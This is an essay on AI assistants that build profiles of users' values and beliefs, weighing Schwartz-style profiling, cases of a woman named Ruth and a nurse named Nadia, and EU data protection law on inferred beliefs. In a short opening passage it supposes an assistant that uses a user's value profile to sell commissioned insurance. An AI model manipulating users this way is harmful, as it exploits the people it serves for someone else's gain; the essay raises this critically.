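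Appealing to someone's values is not wrong in itself. A doctor who knows that a patient wants to dance at her granddaughter's wedding may well mention it when recommending exercise. The doctor wants what is good for the patient and would gladly explain why she mentioned it. An assistant that earns a commission on insurance is not acting for the user's good, and would probably not explain its appeal to the user's values as readily. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend telling users when an answer has been tailored to their values. Such notices help, but people get used to them, so a ban on using value profiles to sell things would protect users better.

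### Keeping people as they are

An assistant with no hidden purpose could still confine people to their present views. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method deliberately drops the values a user ranks low or gives them less weight. The answer then fits the user's profile, but it omits or plays down the considerations most likely to change the user's mind. If a workaholic asked whether to accept another promotion, the assistant would talk about achievement and say little about the friends he no longer sees.

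The danger is greatest for people whose values are still developing. Yun and colleagues worry that an assistant may treat temporary states as permanent traits, for example when a student uses it mostly during exams. Her profile might show someone who cares about little except grades. If the assistant then keeps talking to her about grades, her replies would add evidence for the profile, much as clicks can appear to confirm a social media feed's predictions.

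One reply is that adults' values are fairly stable, so their profiles should not go out of date quickly. Friends also form a settled picture of us, and few people feel trapped by it. But friends see us in different settings, have their own values and sometimes tell us we are wrong. An assistant could provide some of that challenge by presenting the strongest consideration outside the user's profile whenever a decision is important and hard to reverse. Users should also be able to turn the profile off for a conversation to see what the assistant would advise a stranger.

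### Who sets the limits

*Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and her co-authors, proposes dividing control over an assistant's behaviour into three tiers. At the top, national or international law rules out some outputs for everybody, such as help with a terrorist attack. Within the law, the company that provides the assistant can add its own restrictions or requirements. Users can then adapt the assistant to their own preferences and values within both sets of limits.

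The scheme makes clear who is responsible for which decision, and it lets people choose a blunt or devout assistant but not a dangerous one. It still leaves much undecided, as Ruth's question shows.

The law settles very little here. Controlling a partner's money can be part of a criminal offence in England and Wales under a 2015 law, but that law applies to the husband. An assistant can legally help Ruth write to her sister.

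The third tier does not settle it either, because Ruth has not told the assistant to give her advice based on obedience. Software inferred that preference from her chats, and the inference may be wrong. If she has often written that she doesn't want to upset her husband, a model may record that she values harmony when in fact she is afraid of him. If she has never mentioned wanting money of her own, it may treat her silence as indifference. An explicit request for advice in keeping with her faith would have much more authority than an inference, though the assistant would still need to be sure the request came from her, since her husband may have set up the account.

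Most of the decision therefore falls to the company. It could have the assistant defer to the profile, correct Ruth's values or question her.

If the assistant defers, it writes a warm message to the sister and perhaps adds that peace at home is worth a sacrifice. Ruth gets what she asked for and is treated as an adult. If she and her husband have chosen to live this way and she doesn't want the job, she loses nothing. But if she does want it, the assistant has used what it seems to know about her to support the person restricting her, and she loses an income that might one day let her leave.

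If the assistant corrects Ruth, it tells her that her husband's behaviour is financial abuse and urges her to accept the job. This may be true, and she may never have heard it before. But the assistant has heard only Ruth's side, in a few messages, and in many couples one partner manages the money without any abuse. Ruth may feel insulted and stop asking for advice. If her husband reads her messages, the answer could put her in danger, and so could a profile that lists her doubts about him.

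An assistant that questions her would draft the message she asked for, then suggest that she wait to send it until she has considered whether she would want the job if her husband had no objection, and whether she could get money in an emergency without asking him. It would also briefly mention that free, confidential advice about money in relationships is available. It should do so whatever her profile contains, because the profile should affect the tone and emphasis of an answer but never remove facts about a user's safety, money or legal rights.

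Asking Ruth questions has drawbacks too. It takes time, and she only wanted help with a message. The choice of questions also steers her, since asking how her husband would feel would lead her in a different direction. She may give the safe answer if she is frightened, or resent the suspicion if she is content. Even a mild question carries some risk if her husband is watching.

Questioning is still the best of the three because only it can reveal whether the profile is right. If Ruth writes that she would love the job but dreads her husband's reaction, the assistant learns that what looked like a value was at least partly fear. It should stop treating obedience as her priority and ask whether it is safe to go on talking before discussing what she could do. If she answers that they agreed on this arrangement and she would rather be at home, it should help her send the message and not raise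 the matter every time she mentions money. She may have adjusted her wishes to a life with few options, but a chatbot cannot establish that from a conversation, and she now knows where to find advice if she wants it.

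## European law on inferred beliefs

In the European Union (EU), a company can break the law just by recording what it thinks a person believes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts such records regardless of what happens to them later. It therefore contains an answer to the question, raised by the case of Ruth's assistant, of whether inferring people's values can wrong them even if nobody acts on the result.

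Philosophers disagree about whether inferring a fact about someone can violate their privacy. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that nobody has a right that a fact about them stay unknown, although they may have rights against some ways of finding it out. On this view, a company does nothing wrong by drawing conclusions from messages a user freely sent. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson reply in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019) that people who reveal one thing do not give up their privacy over everything others can work out from it. A man who tells colleagues that he can never meet on Friday evenings may not have meant to tell them his religion.

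Records that nobody uses are also a practical concern, because someone could later use them to do harm. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative purposes. Most of the entries were correct, and they harmed nobody at the time. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews.

### What Article 9 covers

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership. It also covers data about health and sexual orientation, among other things. Lawyers call these "special categories". Processing includes almost anything a computer does with data, even storing them.

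The article has ten exceptions. The two most relevant to a chatbot apply when the person has given explicit consent and when the person has "manifestly made public" the data. Companies can often process ordinary personal data because they have a legitimate interest in doing so, or because they need the data to provide a service. Neither reason is enough for the special categories.

Most of Schwartz's ten values are not on the list. A note that a user cares about achievement is ordinary personal data, but a note that she values tradition may reveal her religion. The phrase "philosophical beliefs" is also imprecise. In a 1982 case about corporal punishment in Scottish schools, the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, required philosophical convictions to have a certain seriousness, coherence and importance. Pacifism would surely qualify, but a liking for punctuality would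 not. It is unclear whether the environmental concern of the household with solar panels would qualify.

### Data that reveal a belief indirectly

A Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their private interests. The declarations appeared online and included information about each person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* describes how one man failed to file a declaration, was penalised and went to court. A court in Vilnius referred the case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

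The CJEU ruled in August 2022 that publishing the names of people's partners online was an unjustified interference with privacy. Out-Law reports that the court also held that these names were special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR, because they could indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the same reasoning applies to the other special categories, including religious and political beliefs.

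The second case, Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), concerned Facebook, which had been combining data from its own services with data about users' visits to other companies' websites and apps. In February 2019, Germany's competition authority prohibited the company from collecting data without users' explicit consent (Hamburg data protection authority, *Einordnung des EuGH-Urteils Meta gegen das Bundeskartellamt*, 2023).

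In July 2023, the CJEU held that such data belong to the special categories if they can reveal a protected fact about the user or somebody else. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* gives visits to gay dating sites and political parties' websites as examples. The court added that users do not manifestly make anything public by visiting such sites. It also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

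Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticizes the judges for giving little guidance on when opening a website reveals something sensitive, and for leaving this to the national court. The criticism is fair, since a journalist may read a party's website every day without supporting the party. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the CJEU held that customers' orders were health data even though it was only probable that the medicines were for the customers. It did not say how probable an inference has to be. If a slight probability were enough, a postcode or a shopping list would be sensitive, and Article 9 would cover nearly all personal data.

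This uncertainty matters less when an assistant writes down its conclusion, because a note that a user is religious reveals a religious belief on any reading of the two judgments.

### What ordinary text gives away

Computers could infer beliefs from behaviour well before today's chatbots existed. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their traits. Given the likes of one Christian and one Muslim, their model could tell which was which about 82% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85%.

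Language models made it possible to draw such inferences from ordinary writing without training a special program. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. One clue to location was a user's complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. People who had read the same profiles supplied the answers counted as correct, so the score partly measures agreement between the model and human readers. None of the eight attributes was a religious or political belief.

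GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models are probably better at this. But the many errors in the profiles of Day's users suggest that values are harder to infer than facts about someone's life. Rules on inferred beliefs therefore have to deal with many false profiles as well as accurate ones.

### The AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban applies even if the person consents. It does not cover inferences from what people write, because the content of a message is not biometric data. A company may therefore classify a woman as religious from her messages if she explicitly consents.

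Treating faces and text differently is partly justified. People cannot avoid showing their faces in public, and claims to detect beliefs from faces have a poor scientific record. But text is often better evidence of what someone believes, so an inference from text is more likely to expose something true about them.

Another prohibition covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related rule protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Most of the persuasion described in the previous section, such as an insurance pitch phrased to suit a devoted father, would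 probably not meet all these conditions. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people using special categories of data, but a recommendation within a chatbot's answer may not count as an advertisement.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that *directly* reveal a sensitive characteristic, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The change would have undone much of the Lithuanian judgment. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) objected that companies mostly derive sensitive facts from correlations. Shopping habits may suggest that a woman is pregnant before she knows, and location data can place someone in a gay bar or a hospital.

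The Commission's final proposal dropped the change to the definition of sensitive data (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the EU's data protection board said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. This position would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, with a narrower exception for the special categories of sensitive data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that sensitive data could be in training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's answers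 and away from third parties.

The exception would be of little use to an assistant that profiles its users. An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), stated that the exception should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts, or cases where such data are necessary for the purpose. An assistant that remembers a user's religion to adapt its answers is using that information deliberately.

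The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's plan "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads the plan more narrowly, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The dispute matters most for values that Article 9 doesn't cover, such as ambition or a love of adventure, which companies could record without consent if their interests outweighed those of the people concerned.

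As of December 2026, none of this is law, and the existing GDPR and the two judgments still set the rules on inferred beliefs. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

Regulators are beginning to apply these rules to assistants. On 4 December, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) announced that several companies had given up plans to train models on data from private messages. The statement covers only training, so it does not settle what an assistant may remember about its own user.

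### Three questions about fasting

Suppose Nadia, a nurse in Hamburg, asks an assistant when the sun sets this month, whether eye drops break a fast, and what to eat before dawn so that she doesn't feel faint at work. The assistant adds "values tradition and religious duty" to its memory. That could be true, but Nadia may instead be fasting to please her mother, or asking on behalf of a patient.

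The note very probably falls under Article 9, because it records that she has religious commitments. Since the conversation was private, she has not made anything public. The company therefore needs her explicit consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. A general setting labelled "personalise my experience" would probably not be enough, because she could not learn from it that the assistant will draw conclusions about her religion. She must be able to refuse without losing features that do not depend on the note, and to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it.

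If the questions were about a patient, Nadia couldn't consent on the patient's behalf, and the Facebook ruling also covers information about other people. The Data Protection Commission raises a similar concern about people who write to someone whose assistant can read the messages, and who probably don't know about the assistant.

Nadia also has a right to a copy of her data, which includes the company's conclusions about her as well as what she typed. A copy is easy to provide when the system's memory is a list of sentences, but much harder when the system stores strings of numbers that nobody can read, or works out her religion afresh for each answer and keeps no record. The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though Cornelißen notes that the Council did not say in its press release how much easier. This could affect users who often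 request copies because their profiles keep changing.

The GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected is harder to apply, because it is not obvious what makes a record of someone's values inaccurate. The company could argue that its note is only a prediction and that Nadia did ask three questions about fasting. In a 2025 case from Hungary, the CJEU held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the record, and that the authorities could not demand proof of surgery before correcting a transgender man's recorded gender. If the purpose of Nadia's note is to describe her convictions, her own statement should normally be enough to correct it. People can be wrong about their values, but a company would need much stronger evidence than three questions to keep calling her devout after she denied it.

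If Nadia withdraws her consent, the company must delete the note about her religion unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. To be effective, the deletion must also cover any notes based on it, such as "prefers modest clothing". If the old conversation remains, the assistant may infer her religion again. The company could add an instruction not to infer Nadia's religion, but that instruction would itself suggest there was something to infer. A rule against recording any user's religion without asking would avoid this problem.

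### Wrong inferences and right ones

If an inference about Nadia is wrong, she may get advice meant for somebody else, or find it insulting to be labelled "traditional" on the basis of three practical questions. A correct inference exposes her, because it gives a company a fact that she may have kept from her employer or her family.

More accurate software reduces the harm of misdescribing people but increases the harm of exposing their beliefs. If an assistant records 1,000 people as religious, raising the number it gets right from 700 to 900 cuts the number it misdescribes from 300 to 100, but exposes the beliefs of 200 more people. Not everyone whose beliefs it records correctly will mind, but the company can't know who does without asking.

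Correcting an error can also expose someone. If an assistant wrongly records a man as devout, he can correct the record only by revealing that he is not, which may be dangerous if his family shares the account. Deletion is therefore a better remedy than correction for records of belief, since it does not require anyone to disclose what they believe.

The CJEU was right to treat correct and incorrect inferences alike. If only correct inferences were illegal, people would have to confirm their beliefs before they could complain. Banning only incorrect ones would leave the most intrusive systems least exposed to legal action.

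### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think the GDPR still protects people poorly against conclusions that others draw about them. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they point out that its rights work best for data people have provided, and that earlier CJEU rulings gave people little power to challenge an assessment based on those data. The right to take a copy of one's data to a rival service, for example, covers what a person provided but not what a company inferred.

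Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences" that would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify and affect important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person it describes could challenge the inference afterwards.

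Nadia's note would do badly on this test because three questions are weak evidence, and people who ask for help with a practical problem do not expect a judgment of their character. Her religion may be relevant to advice about meals, but hardly to advice about applying for a promotion. Accuracy is not enough to pass the test, because a reliable inference could still rest on data that nobody should use this way.

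One objection is that "acceptable" is vague, and companies would be the first to interpret it. Regulators and courts could define the word more precisely over time, as they have with "fair", but until then cautious companies would do too little and bold ones too much. Another objection is that companies would have to reveal trade secrets. The CJEU has since weakened this objection by ruling in 2025 that a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the procedure had used her data. A court or regulator can examine any disputed secrets.

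The requirement of statistical reliability raises a harder problem, because a company can't show that it infers religion accurately without knowing the actual religion of many users. A rule meant to protect privacy would therefore encourage the collection of more sensitive data. Volunteers could supply it, as they did in the study by Yun and colleagues, but people who hide their beliefs are unlikely to volunteer, and they have the most to lose. For religious and political beliefs, requiring the person's consent would be better than letting a company proceed because it has shown that its guesses are usually right.

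### Adaptation that users want

Strict rules also disadvantage people who would welcome the inference. If Nadia does fast, she may like an assistant that stops suggesting lunch during Ramadan without her having to explain why each time. An assistant with no information about her religion will not be neutral, because language models generally lean towards Western values. Companies may also need data on religion to find out whether their products serve Muslims worse than other users.

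Read literally, the GDPR may even obstruct the help she asked for. Her question about eye drops reveals something about her health and perhaps her religion, and Article 9 has no exception for providing a service the user has requested. An assistant might therefore need her explicit consent before answering. Since this would benefit nobody, legislators could sensibly add an exception for using sensitive information to answer the question that contains it, as long as the company does not keep the information for other purposes.

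Requests for consent can also become a nuisance that people click away. To address this, the Council's proposals on cookie banners include one-click refusal and a four-month wait before a website may ask again. If an assistant asked permission for every inference, most users would soon agree to everything.

These are good reasons to ask less often and more precisely, but not to drop the requirement. An assistant can answer Nadia's questions first and then ask whether she wants it to remember that she fasts during Ramadan. If she says yes, the company has her consent and a more accurate record than "values tradition and religious duty", which she never claimed. If she was asking for a patient, she can say no without explaining herself, and the assistant should record nothing.
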